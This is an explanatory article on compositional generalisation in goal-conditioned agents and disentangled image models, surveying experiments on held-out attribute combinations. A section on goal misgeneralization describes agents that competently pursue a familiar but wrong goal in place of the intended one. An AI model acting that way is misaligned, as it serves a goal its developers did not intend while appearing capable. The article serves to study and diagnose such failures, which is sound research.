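# Unseen combinations of goal attributes: do goal-conditioned agents pursue them or substitute familiar ones?

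## What counts as an unseen combination, and what counts as pursuing it

A goal-conditioned agent is an AI system that takes a description of its goal as an input, alongside its current observations. The description may be a written instruction ("find a red ball"), a list of target coordinates, or a photograph of the finished arrangement. The same network can serve many goals, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from a reward signal, has a single goal fixed by that signal. Examples of goal-conditioned agents include robot arms that follow typed commands and simulated characters trained in virtual rooms and mazes.

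Goals combine attributes such as colour, shape, object and position, and these have too many combinations for any training dataset to cover. Developers therefore rely on agents to handle combinations they have never met. Agents sometimes do, but at other times they competently carry out a familiar goal that resembles the requested one. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the objects that six robot policies had learned to pick up, and the arms mostly went back to where those objects had stood during training. How common this is, and whether some internal representations prevent it, are empirical questions whose answers depend heavily on how an experimenter defines a new combination and what counts as pursuing it.

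### Goals as combinations of attributes

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. For a goal-conditioned agent, it has the form π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given the current state s and the goal g. Robotics uses different letters for the same idea. For example, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) write π(a | o, l) in *When Vision Overrides Language* for a policy that maps a camera observation o and an instruction l to arm movements.

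The goal encoder is the part of the network that turns g into the internal code that the rest of the policy uses. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, by Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), the encoder is a small recurrent network that reads the instruction word by word and outputs a vector of 128 numbers. The agent joins that vector to the features its vision network extracts from the screen, and another recurrent network turns the result into a probability for each action. An agent can therefore fail on an unfamiliar goal in two ways. The encoder may produce the code for a different goal, or the code may be right but the policy has not learned how to respond to it. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, make the same distinction for image-generating models, separating encoder errors from decoder errors.

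An attribute is one dimension along which goals vary. If attribute i can take any value in a set Aᵢ, the space of goals is the product A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₖ, and each goal is a point in it. In the mazes in Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, three colours and four shapes give twelve possible training goals. The number of possible goals grows much faster when a goal is an arrangement of several objects. Three distinct objects and ten places, with at most one object to a place, allow 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 arrangements, and five objects allow 30,240. If each of the original three objects can also take any of four colours, the 720 arrangements become 46,080.

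Training includes a subset of these points. Coverage means both the share of the space that the subset takes up and its layout, since an agent trained on a hundred arrangements scattered over the 720 learns something different from one trained on a hundred that all have the cup in the leftmost place. A held-out combination is a point outside the subset, but each of its values occurs in at least one training point. *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (2022) includes the same condition in its definition, requiring each factor of a test label to appear in some training label.

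### Four tests under one name

Researchers use "compositional", "combinatorial" and "systematic" generalisation almost interchangeably to describe several different experiments. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Rish, 2023) describes compositional generalisation in reinforcement learning as coping with new combinations of tasks, and gives both a changed number of entities and a changed composition of goals as examples. It helps to distinguish these two changes.

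The simplest test combines two attributes of one object. An agent practises finding blue boxes and red balls, and the experimenter then asks it for a blue ball. For their version, Hill and colleagues split the colours into two groups and the shapes into two groups, which gave four blocks of colour–shape pairs. They trained the agent on three blocks and kept the fourth for testing.

Another test puts a familiar object in a familiar place where that object has never been. During training, the butter is always on the left and the milk on the right, so an agent can do well by treating the word "butter" as the name of a location. In the test, the butter is on the right. Unlike a ball's colour, which stays the same wherever the ball goes, an object's place is a relation between the object and the room, and it largely determines which movements the arm has to make.

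A scene can also combine familiar objects, such as a mug, a plate and a kettle, that never appeared together in training. The requested goal may then be familiar even though the combination of objects is new. In Brown and Young's simplest kind of training, each maze held one object, the goal. Their test mazes held two, and they point out that nothing in the training objective determines what an agent should do when it faces such a pair.

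Finally, some tests use more objects than appeared in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses two terms from linguistics to distinguish such tests from tests of recombination. Systematicity is the recombination of known parts, such as stacking known blocks in a new configuration. Productivity is going beyond the length or number seen in training, such as stacking more blocks. A larger number of blocks is a new value of the attribute "number of objects", so these tests require more than recombination.

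*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a traffic example to show that data from smaller scenes may reveal little about larger ones. When no pedestrian is crossing, a car tends to brake under one hypothesis if any of the signals that control it shows "walk", and under another if an odd number of them do. The two hypotheses predict the same data as long as each car has at most one signal. If a car has two signals and both show "walk", the probability of braking is 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second.

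A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence that an agent will do well on the others. An agent might handle new combinations of colour and shape but still look for each object only where it appeared in training.

### Easy hold-outs, hard hold-outs and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues call the use of familiar values in an unfamiliar combination "combinatorial interpolation", and illustrate it with a simulator that has two settings. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 uses two familiar values that never occurred together. A test at friction 0.2 involves a value outside the training range, and that is extrapolation. (The survey also describes combinatorial interpolation as staying inside the convex hull of the training points. That does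 not fit its own example, because the point (0.5, 0.5) lies outside the triangle that those points span. The value-by-value reading is the useful one.)

So a failure on a held-out combination is a failure of interpolation, at least when each attribute is considered separately. An unfamiliar colour or an unexplored part of the room cannot explain it, because every attribute value appeared in training. The agent failed to learn that the attributes vary independently.

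The difficulty of the test depends heavily on how much the experimenter removes. The standard illustration is dSprites, a set of computer-generated images in which a square, an ellipse or a heart varies in size, rotation and position. In the easy hold-out, which Montero and colleagues call "recombination-to-element", only one full combination of all the attributes is missing. In the hard one, "recombination-to-range", every example that combines certain values of a few attributes is missing.

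Tonnaer's thesis lists the exact exclusions. In its easy case for dSprites, the excluded images show ellipses that are small, rotated by between 120 and 240 degrees, and in the right-hand two fifths of the image. This "one combination" is therefore a small block of combinations, making up two to three per cent of the images if the values are evenly spread. Any three of the four conditions still occur together in the training images, which include, for example, larger ellipses and small squares at the same angles and in the same part of the image.

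The hard case in *Lost in Latent Space* removes every image with a square in the right half, whatever the square's size or rotation. This removes about a sixth of the data and leaves no examples of the pair "square, right". Hill and colleagues' colour–shape split is a hard hold-out in the same sense, since a whole group of colours never appears with a whole group of shapes.

Extrapolation requires a value that never appeared in training. Brown and Young's test mazes included two shapes that were absent from all of their training runs. Mishandling a shape the agent has never encountered is a more excusable mistake, and such results provide little evidence about recombination.

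### Three ways to fail

Suppose the agent that knows blue boxes and red balls is asked for a blue ball. If it walks straight to a blue box, this is substitution, the competent pursuit of a familiar combination in place of the requested one. If it produces something between several familiar responses that matches none of them, this is blending, as when a gripper closes on empty table halfway between two places it learned to reach. If it circles the room until time runs out, this is incompetence. Image models make the same kinds of error. When Montero and colleagues' models had to reproduce a square on the right, they typically drew an ellipse in the correct place.

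A success rate does not distinguish between the three. In Hill and colleagues' paper, two experiments ended with the same test accuracy of 0.40, although the agents failed in different ways. In one, the agent had learned to obey instructions like "find something that is not a box" for only six objects, and then had to apply "not" to others in a room with two objects. It went to the object it should have avoided more often than to the correct one. In the other, a grid-world agent had to put objects on a bed after learning only to pick those objects up. It failed sometimes by putting the wrong object on the bed and sometimes by running out of time without acting decisively. Because time-outs also lower the score, even a score below chance does not prove that an agent is heading for the wrong object.

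To tell the failures apart, a test first needs distractors that share an attribute with the target. If the blue ball stands next to a red box, an agent that ignores shape will still pass. Hill and colleagues therefore used rooms in which the other object had either the target's colour or its shape. Guessing in advance which attribute an agent will follow is risky. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape, 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way). Brown and Young found that other maze agents usually favoured shape over colour.

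The test also needs a chance level. An agent that picks at random between two objects is right half the time, but 50 per cent may be too low a baseline. In Hill and colleagues' rooms, an agent that attends only to colour is always right when the distractor shares the target's shape, and right half the time when the distractor shares the target's colour. If both kinds of room are equally common, it scores 75 per cent without combining the two attributes. The fair comparison is with a policy that ignores part of the goal. Langosco and colleagues computed a baseline of this sort for CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin sat at the right-hand end of every training level and at random spots in the test levels. An agent that runs to the end will bump into some coins on the way, so they measured how many it would collect if the coin were invisible to it.

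The most important evidence is a record of where the agent went. For each pair of objects, Brown and Young ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. These counts distinguish substitution from incompetence. Robot studies use similar records, such as which object the gripper touches (Fang and colleagues) or where it first closes (Zhang and colleagues). Detecting blending requires recording the location as well as the object, since a blended movement may not end at any object.

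### Substitution as goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers call the competent pursuit of a wrong goal "goal misgeneralization". In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say it occurs when a model in the test setting has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behavior is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well, and they do not require it to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues define it more statistically, as low reward combined with a path that is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed policies than under a mixture of arbitrary ones. They do not separately require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal.

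An example from Shah and colleagues distinguishes goal misgeneralization from other failures. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a world it shared with a bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization, because no goal explains the stuck agent's behaviour.

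Substitution fits this definition well. The training signal was correct for every goal it covered, and on those goals "fetch what the instruction names" and "fetch the trained object that best matches the instruction" lead to identical behaviour, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. The two goals first lead to different behaviour when the agent is asked for a blue ball. An agent that then navigates smoothly to the blue box, and could have reached the ball just as easily, has kept its skill and applied it to the wrong goal. An agent that wanders about has lost the skill, and there is no other goal to attribute to it. Blending usually counts as incompetence too, although one could always posit a goal of reaching the midpoint. The difference matters in practice because *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022)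 argues that giving an agent a better model of how the world responds to its actions should reduce incompetence, but could make it more effective at pursuing a wrong goal.

### Representations that might prevent the error

Many proposed remedies change how the network stores a goal or a scene. A factored representation is a code divided into parts that can be set separately. For balls that differ in hue h and size r, the pair (h + r, h − r) is a factored code, because either number can change while the other stays fixed, but neither number is the hue or the size. A disentangled representation is a factored code in which each part tracks one real attribute, in this case (h, r). Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The role of disentanglement in generalisation*, define disentanglement similarly, as representing separate factors of variation in separate variables.

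When a scene contains several objects, a representation must also keep track of which value belongs to which object, which is called binding. The list "blue, red, ball, box" could describe either a blue ball and a red box or a red ball and a blue box. An object-centric representation handles binding by using a set of vectors, called slots, ideally one for each object, such as (blue, ball) in one slot and (red, box) in another. Even with slots, a network could store "blue ball" as one indivisible pattern, and then it would be no better prepared for a ball in a new colour.

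A more explicit scheme ties each value to a named role. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), a query for an object whose colour is yellow retrieves a yellow triangle from memory, and a second query for that object's shape returns "triangle".

The hope behind all of these is that a network that stores colour separately from shape can combine any colour with any shape. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports an argument for adding slots, which is that disentangled image models may have failed on new combinations because they never divided the image into parts and so could not change a property of one part alone. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* describes the link between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear, citing evidence that highly disentangled models still fail when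 the attributes interact.

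## When a held-out combination can be inferred in theory

Suppose a network has to assign a number to every coloured shape, such as the reward for fetching it, and the training data cover three of the four combinations of two colours and two shapes.

| | Cube | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | ? |

The three known numbers do not constrain the fourth. A blue ball could be worth 2 or 200, and a large enough network can fit the training data perfectly in either case. Inferring the blue ball's value requires an assumption about how colour and shape combine.

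Ejaz and Bareinboim prove a general version of this for scenes made of related objects. For any process that might have generated the training scenes, there is another that produces the same data for every training combination but different data for the unseen one. Their two rules for when a car brakes are an example of such a pair. Knowing which objects are in the new scene and how they are related does not remove the ambiguity. Any guarantee about new combinations therefore requires a further assumption.

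### Completing the table

The simplest assumption is an additive readout, in which the output is a contribution from the colour plus a contribution from the shape. Changing a red cube to a blue one lowers the output from 5 to 4. The same change must then lower the output for a ball from 3 to 2, so the output for the held-out blue ball is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2.

A learner that copies the nearest familiar cell, the numerical counterpart of substitution, instead returns 4 if it treats the blue cube as the closest match and 3 if it chooses the red ball. Averaging the two gives 3.5, a simple case of blending. A learner could also assume that colour multiplies the value instead of adding to it. Blue cubes are worth four fifths as much as red ones, so a blue ball would be worth four fifths of 3, or 2.4.

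The additive answer is wrong whenever colour and shape interact. Let c be 1 for blue and 0 for red, and let s be 1 for a ball and 0 for a cube. The formula 5 − c − 2s + kcs fits the three known cells for every value of k, because the product cs is zero in all of them. The blue ball is worth 2 + k, so the training data don't determine its value.

The layout of the known cells matters too. If training had covered only the red cube (5) and the blue ball (2), even an additive learner could not fill in the red ball, because the drop of 3 might come from the colour, the shape or both. In the original table, the blue cube shares its colour with the blue ball and its shape with the red cube, so a learner can separate the two contributions.

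### Choosing an object

Agents more often choose an object than estimate a number. An agent that has fetched red cubes, red balls and blue cubes might be asked for a blue ball in a room that holds a blue ball, a red ball and a blue cube. If it scores each object by counting the attributes that match the request, the blue ball scores 2 and the other objects score 1 each, so it picks the blue ball even though it has never fetched one.

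An agent could instead remember whole combinations, giving one point to any kind of object that has earned it a reward. The target then scores 0 and each distractor scores 1, so the agent goes to a distractor. A trained network may use both matching and memory. If memory adds m points to a familiar object's matching score, the target scores 2 and each distractor scores 1 + m, so the agent substitutes a familiar object once m exceeds 1.

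### What kernel models can do with a new combination

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, work out how such mixtures behave in kernel models, which are networks where training changes only the last layer. The earlier layers turn the input into fixed features, and the last layer learns a weight for each feature. The output for a new input x is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K measures how much the features of two inputs overlap.

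The central assumption is that K, the measure of similarity between two inputs, depends only on how many components they share. A red ball is then as similar to a blue ball as to a red cube. The assumption holds for a list of zeros and ones that marks colour and shape separately, and for the features that an infinitely wide network with random weights computes from such a list.

Under this assumption, the output for a training example has the form

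f = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape).

The last term lets the model fit any training data, including exceptions. But the term is built from training examples that share both components with the input, and a held-out combination has none. For the blue ball, the term is therefore zero, and the model can only add f₁(blue) to f₂(ball).

With more than two components, the model can also use any partial combination that occurred in training, so it can infer the matching score from the choice task. Each candidate object in that task has four components: the requested colour and shape, and the object's own colour and shape. A blue ball offered in response to "blue ball" is new as a whole, but the agent has seen blue objects when blue was requested (blue cubes) and balls when a ball was requested (red balls). Adding the values of those two pairs gives the right score.

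Other tasks cannot be solved by adding a value for the first item to a value for the second, which is all the model can do on new pairs. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the model has to output 1 for two members of the same class and −1 otherwise. After learning that A goes with B and B with C, it should infer that A goes with C. But if f is the model's output, adding values forces f(A, C) + f(D, F) to equal f(A, F) + f(D, C), while the correct answers add up to 2 on the left and −2 on the right. The model can infer rankings, however. After learning that A > B and B > C, it can output the difference between two items' ranks, because that difference is a sum of one value for each item.

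### Memorisation leaks and shortcuts

A kernel model may fail even on a task it could solve in principle. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which usually spreads weight over all the useful features. If some features represent whole combinations, they produce part of the model's output during training but contribute nothing on a new combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

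The coloured shapes show the size of the effect. If identical objects have similarity 1, objects that share one attribute 0.4, and objects that share none 0, the weights that reproduce 5, 3 and 4 give the blue ball a value of about 1.76 instead of 2. If the similarity for one shared attribute is only 0.1, the value falls to 0.61. At 0.5, the model gives exactly 2 because it no longer has any features for whole combinations.

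Lippl and Stachenfeld derive a formula for a family of addition tasks. Each component has a hidden value, and the target is the sum of two such values. Training covers every pair that includes at least one of p chosen values, with the values averaging zero both overall and among those p. The model's answers on new pairs are the correct sums multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of the representation devoted to each single component. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, the model returns two thirds of the correct sum. With p = 4 it returns about 89 per cent. Very deep random networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity are the extreme case, since nearly all of their representation stands for whole combinations and they work like look-up tables.

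A memorisation leak shrinks the output but doesn't necessarily change which object scores highest. Shortcut bias is a more serious problem. Lippl and Stachenfeld study it with a task in which two features each point to category 1 or category 2, and a context cue determines which feature decides the answer, much as an instruction specifies which attribute an agent should attend to. The hardest version leaves out every case in which the first feature points to 2 and the second to 1.

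That omission makes the cue itself predictive of the answer. In the remaining data, the answer is category 1 in two thirds of the cases where the first feature counts, and category 2 in two thirds of the cases where the second counts. A model can learn this regularity and memorise the exceptions, but it then scores 0 per cent on the omitted cases, where the regularity is always wrong. Each kernel model examined scored either 0 or 100 per cent on a given version of the task, depending on how strongly it represented pairs of components compared with single ones. When training omitted fewer cases, a much wider range of models succeeded.

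### How far the kernel theory carries to deep networks

The theory assumes that all colours are equally similar, which is not true in real networks, but it still holds when some attributes weigh more than others. If the similarities vary at random, individual models can be far from additive, but their deviations average out. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same pattern in kernel models that used disentangled image representations learned from dSprites. The outputs were additive when averaged over randomly chosen tasks.

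Fixed features are a stronger assumption. They approximate very wide networks and those that start from large weights well, but networks that start from small weights change their features substantially during training. To test whether the predictions held when features can change, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained all layers of convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on images that placed digits or photographs side by side. Additive formulas predicted the networks' outputs well. On the addition task, the networks underestimated new sums roughly in proportion to their size, and more training rows and columns reduced the error. On the hardest context task, all three architectures did worse than chance.

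This is good evidence that the two failure modes occur outside the kernel setting. It is much weaker evidence that deep networks share the kernel models' limits, because an additive formula can solve these tasks. The theory gives no quantitative bounds for deep networks, and Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other learning mechanisms could overcome the restriction.

### Recombining whole objects in images

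The kernel theory assumes that the components of an input are already separate, but an agent given a photograph of its goal must first find the objects in it. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) ask when an autoencoder is guaranteed to find the objects in new combinations. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image, here into slots, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them.

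The guarantee assumes that the training images show every possible configuration of each object, though not every combination of configurations. A configuration includes the object's colour, shape, size and position. The guarantee therefore covers new combinations of familiar configurations, but not a blue ball if training never showed one, or butter on the right if training always showed it on the left, because those configurations are themselves new.

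The set of training scenes must also be convex, meaning that it contains every scene on a straight line between any two of its members in the space of object properties. In their experiments, the properties of two objects varied together along a diagonal strip. Many natural hold-outs break this condition. For example, removing every scene with one object in the right half and the other in the top half leaves an L-shaped region, and a straight line between its two arms can pass through the removed scenes.

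The theorem also requires images to be compositional, here meaning that each pixel depends on at most one object at a time. The pixels of a single object must also share information, so that no part of it could be treated as a separate object. If the decoder is compositional too and the autoencoder reconstructs the training images perfectly, each slot captures exactly one object. Without such restrictions, a network could mix two objects across its slots and still reconstruct every training image.

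This result holds only for the training scenes. A decoder could draw a red square correctly beside every object it was paired with in training but distort it in a new pairing. An additive decoder avoids this error because it draws each slot separately and sums the drawings. Once it has learned to draw the square, it draws it the same way whatever the other slots contain.

The encoder may still fill the slots with the wrong values when given a new combination, because training has only required it to handle familiar scenes. This can happen even though the decoder would draw the scene correctly from the right values. An agent that used such an encoder to read a goal photograph could receive the code for a different goal.

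Wiedemer and colleagues correct this with a compositional consistency loss. The training procedure encodes two images and builds a new set of slots by mixing slots from each. The decoder renders the resulting scene, the encoder encodes that rendering, and the loss penalises any difference between the recovered slots and the mixed set. This trains the encoder on combinations that no training image contains. In a modified version of Slot Attention, a widely used object-centric model, an additive decoder alone raised the accuracy with which slots captured objects in new combinations only from 0.81 to 0.83 (R², where 1 is perfect). Adding the consistency loss raised it to 0.92. Wiedemer and colleagues caution that random mixing could produce implausible scenes in richer data, such as a scene with two backgrounds.

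### When objects interact

Additivity is too strict for ordinary scenes because objects occlude one another. When a mug stands in front of a plate, the overlapping pixels show the mug, not the sum of the two. Object-centric models usually handle this with masks that make the slots compete for each pixel. What the plate's slot contributes then depends on where the mug is, so the decoder is no longer additive. Reflections and shadows cause similar problems.

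*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the requirement by allowing objects to interact, as long as parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. For example, moving the front half of a car without the back half destroys the car, whereas moving the whole car past a building changes a few reflections.

The order of interaction between two objects is defined by the partial derivatives of the image, f, with respect to their properties, x and y. With no interaction, no pixel depends on both objects. With first-order interaction, a pixel may depend on both, but changing x does not alter how the pixel changes with y (∂²f/∂x∂y = 0), so the objects' effects are additive. With second-order interaction, the mixed second derivative can be non-zero, but all third derivatives that involve both objects must be zero. Brady and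 colleagues prove that disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations are possible up to second order, provided that interactions within each object are one order higher than those between objects. They conjecture that the same holds for higher orders.

The gain is modest because vanishing third derivatives allow only products such as kxy with a constant k. In the table of coloured shapes, this is like allowing the term kcs and estimating k from other cells in which both attributes differ from the red cube. If c and s are numerical scales such as hue and elongation, one such cell determines k for all the others. Occlusion generally breaks even this condition, because the edge of a moving object covers and uncovers what lies behind it in a way that no fixed product can describe. Brady and colleagues do not think the restriction can simply be dropped, since the training scenes may form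 a thin curve through a high-dimensional space, and an arbitrary image-generating process could do anything away from that curve.

Acting on objects raises a further binding problem, because a model has to match each action to the object it moves. In *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022) study networks that predict the effects of actions. In their Rush Hour environment, commands are relative to the car, so "right" moves a south-facing car west. They prove that a slot-based model can generalise perfectly to new sets of known objects if it binds each action to the slot of the object it moves.

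### A table of states and goals

Reinforcement learning has its own version of table completion. A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given state. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, extend it to V(s, g), the value of state s when the goal is g. They arrange the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and look for a short vector φ(s) for each row and ψ(g) for each column such that

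V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g).

The number of entries in each vector is the rank of the approximation. Two neural networks then learn to produce these vectors from descriptions of the state and the goal.

Assuming that the table has low rank can also determine a missing cell, as additivity did for the coloured shapes. At rank one, each cell is a row number times a column number, so the blue ball gets the multiplicative answer of 2.4. At rank two, any number could fill the missing cell of a two-by-two table, so the assumption doesn't help. A low-rank factorisation is informative only when the rank is small compared with the table and enough cells are known.

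These conditions held in small grid worlds. Schaul and colleagues found that a low rank was enough for near-optimal behaviour, although the value estimates kept improving as the rank grew. Performance declined gradually as they removed more state–goal pairs, so the method could estimate the value of a familiar goal from a familiar state even when training had never paired the two.

A goal that never appeared in training has an empty column, which any vector ψ(g) fits, so the estimate depends entirely on how the goal network generalises. When Schaul and colleagues withheld a random half of the goals, the network interpolated well enough to be useful. When they trained it on goals in three rooms and tested it on goals in a fourth, policy quality was 24 per cent (± 8), on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100.

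"Blue ball" is an empty column of this kind, and finding its vector is the original table-completion problem with vectors in place of numbers. An additive goal network would compute ψ(blue cube) + ψ(red ball) − ψ(red cube). This helps if φ(s) records whether the agent is next to something blue and whether it is next to a ball, because the value then peaks at the blue ball, as the matching score did. It doesn't help if φ(s) records only the agent's position on a map, because the formula then combines the values of three other places, regardless of where the blue ball is.

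*Bilinear value networks* (2022) criticises the dot product for capturing only linear relationships between states and goals, and proposes a goal vector that also depends on the current state. This makes the function more expressive but weakens the constraint used to infer the missing cells.

### Goal encoders trained by reward

None of these results covers the usual case of an agent that learns its goal encoder and its policy together from reward. The kernel theory assumes fixed features and correct target outputs. Wiedemer and colleagues train their encoder to reproduce images, which forces it to keep everything visible about an object. Training on reward doesn't require this. An agent trained only on blue boxes and red balls can ignore colour without losing any reward, because shape alone identifies every goal it has trained on.

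In reward-driven training, the data also depend on the agent's behaviour, and the agent may rarely visit the states that matter for a new goal. Schaul and colleagues encountered this problem when they switched from training on known values to learning from experience. Training the value function directly on its own estimates tended to be unstable. The function generalised well once training included about a quarter of the possible state–goal pairs, but it never reached optimal performance. This figure is for state–goal pairs, so it can't be used to estimate how many colour–shape combinations a goal encoder would need.

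## Reconstruction tests of disentangled representations

The most direct test of whether disentangled representations help with new combinations of attributes uses no agent. A researcher removes some combinations from a set of images, trains a network to compress and reconstruct the rest, and then gives it an image of a missing combination. A network that has learned the attributes separately should reconstruct this image as well as any other.

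### Variational autoencoders

Most of these experiments use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose code for an image is a short list of numbers called latent variables. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1).

The second term is zero when the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every image, in which case the code carries no information about the image. Any information in the code therefore increases this term, which is weighted by β. A standard VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE uses a higher value, which in practice encourages each latent variable to track a separate attribute but makes the redrawn images less accurate. Another variant, FactorVAE, adds a penalty on statistical dependence between the latent variables,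 weighted by γ.

Neither kind of pressure guarantees disentanglement. A network can redraw a ball from h + r and h − r just as well as from its hue h and size r separately. Researchers therefore measure disentanglement after training. One common method fits a regression that predicts the true attributes from the latent variables, then scores each variable by how concentrated its regression weights are on a single attribute. Scores range from 0, for a variable that helps equally to predict every attribute, to 1, for a variable that helps to predict only one. With five attributes, a variable split evenly between two of them scores 1 − log₅ 2, or about 0.57.

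### Disentangled codes and hard hold-outs

In *The role of disentanglement in generalisation*, Montero and colleagues trained standard VAEs, β-VAEs with β at 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with γ at 20, 50 and 100 on dSprites and 3D Shapes. Each 3D Shapes image shows a single object in a room, and the images vary in the colours of the floor, wall and object and in the object's shape, size and orientation. They trained each model three times and reported the most disentangled run, which was the one most likely to show any benefit of disentanglement.

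The easy hold-out on dSprites divided each of the five attributes into three bins and removed one of the resulting 243 blocks. Separate versions of the hard hold-out removed all squares on the right, all large squares, or all squares rotated by more than 90 degrees, with very similar results. On 3D Shapes, the hard hold-out removed oblong objects in half of the colour range. A third test removed every image with a shape on the right, so the models had to extrapolate.

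All the models passed the easy hold-out test, but none passed the two hard ones, regardless of how disentangled their representations were. On the easy test, the more entangled models tended to reconstruct the images slightly better, because the β-VAE with β = 12 often drew small ellipses as circles.

Disentanglement affected how the models failed. On the hard hold-out, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, which keeps the pixel error fairly low across many possible shapes. More disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had seen there. In the terms used for agents, the first error resembles blending and the second is substitution.

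Montero and colleagues also bypassed the encoder by training a decoder directly on the true attribute values, which form a perfectly disentangled code. The decoder had a lower error than the complete models on held-out images but still failed to draw the missing combination of shape and position, or of shape and colour. The researchers suggest that a network may also need a mechanism that binds the separate values together while keeping them independent. They also raise the possibility that sufficiently rich training could let a network recombine attributes without disentangling them.

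### A task that requires recombination

One objection to these results is that redrawing an image gives a network little reason to learn how attributes combine. Montero and colleagues answered it with an image composition task. The network receives an original image, a second image and a query that names one attribute. It has to redraw the original with that attribute copied from the second image. If the original shows a small heart on the left, the second image shows a large ellipse on the right and the query is "shape", the correct output is a small ellipse on the left.

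The 2021 version of this task produced the same pattern. With the easy hold-out, the loss was 37 on training examples and 14 on test examples. With the hard hold-out, it was 50 on training examples and 346 on test examples.

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero and colleagues used the task to obtain highly disentangled models and then looked inside them. The encoder turns both images into codes, and the network mixes the codes according to

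z_out = (1 − c) ⊙ z_original + c ⊙ z_second,

where c contains one weight per latent variable and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In the "fixed" version, the query itself serves as c, so the query "shape" always swaps the same latent variable. This works only if that variable holds the shape and nothing else. In the "learned" version, the network calculates c from the query and the two codes. The network also has to redraw both input images, which means that its encoder and decoder can be tested afterwards as an ordinary autoencoder.

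The study used three datasets, with a hard hold-out for each:

- From dSprites, the researchers removed all squares in the right half of the image.
- From 3D Shapes, they removed pill-shaped objects in the second half of the colour range, which includes the blues and purples. They also dropped every other colour from the whole dataset so that the codes would be easier to tell apart.
- From MPI3D, a collection of real and synthetic images of an object on a robot arm, they removed cylinders whenever the arm was past the midpoint of one of its two axes. They kept the other axis fixed, and left out cones and hexagonal objects altogether because these look too much like pyramids and cylinders.

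The models chosen for display typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95, though some scored lower, down to 0.68 for one MPI3D model. They reconstructed the training images accurately. On held-out images, they usually kept the position or colour and replaced the shape. Squares became ellipses, pills became spheres of the right colour, and cylinders became pyramids at the right height.

The losses confirm that a better disentanglement score did not help. A dSprites model with a nearly perfect score had a loss of 7.5 on training images and 367 on held-out ones. A similar model that scored 0.88 had losses of 8.4 and 183. This doesn't prove that disentanglement does harm, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a sharp but wrong ellipse may have a higher loss than a vague blob.

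Several changes to the models and data did not fix the problem. Removing squares from half the image makes squares rarer, but correcting this by showing every shape equally often did not stop the models from swapping shapes. CascadeVAE, whose discrete latent variables might suit a category such as shape, replaced some squares with hearts, though it was not highly disentangled. Commutative LieGroupVAE, which learns how each attribute transforms an image, was highly disentangled and made more varied mistakes. It sometimes mixed shapes and colours and drew some squares as heart-like blobs.

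### Encoder errors and decoder errors

If a model reconstructs a square as an ellipse, the encoder may have assigned the square an ellipse's code, or the decoder may have produced the wrong image from the correct code.

The 2021 decoder was given the true attribute values, so its errors can only have been decoder errors. To look for encoder errors, Montero and colleagues plotted the latent variables that best matched the relevant attributes, such as shape and horizontal position. In a well-disentangled model, the training combinations formed a neat grid. The codes for the held-out combinations were more scattered, and their averages had shifted from the empty grid points where they belonged towards combinations from training. The shift was clear on dSprites and 3D Shapes and milder on MPI3D.

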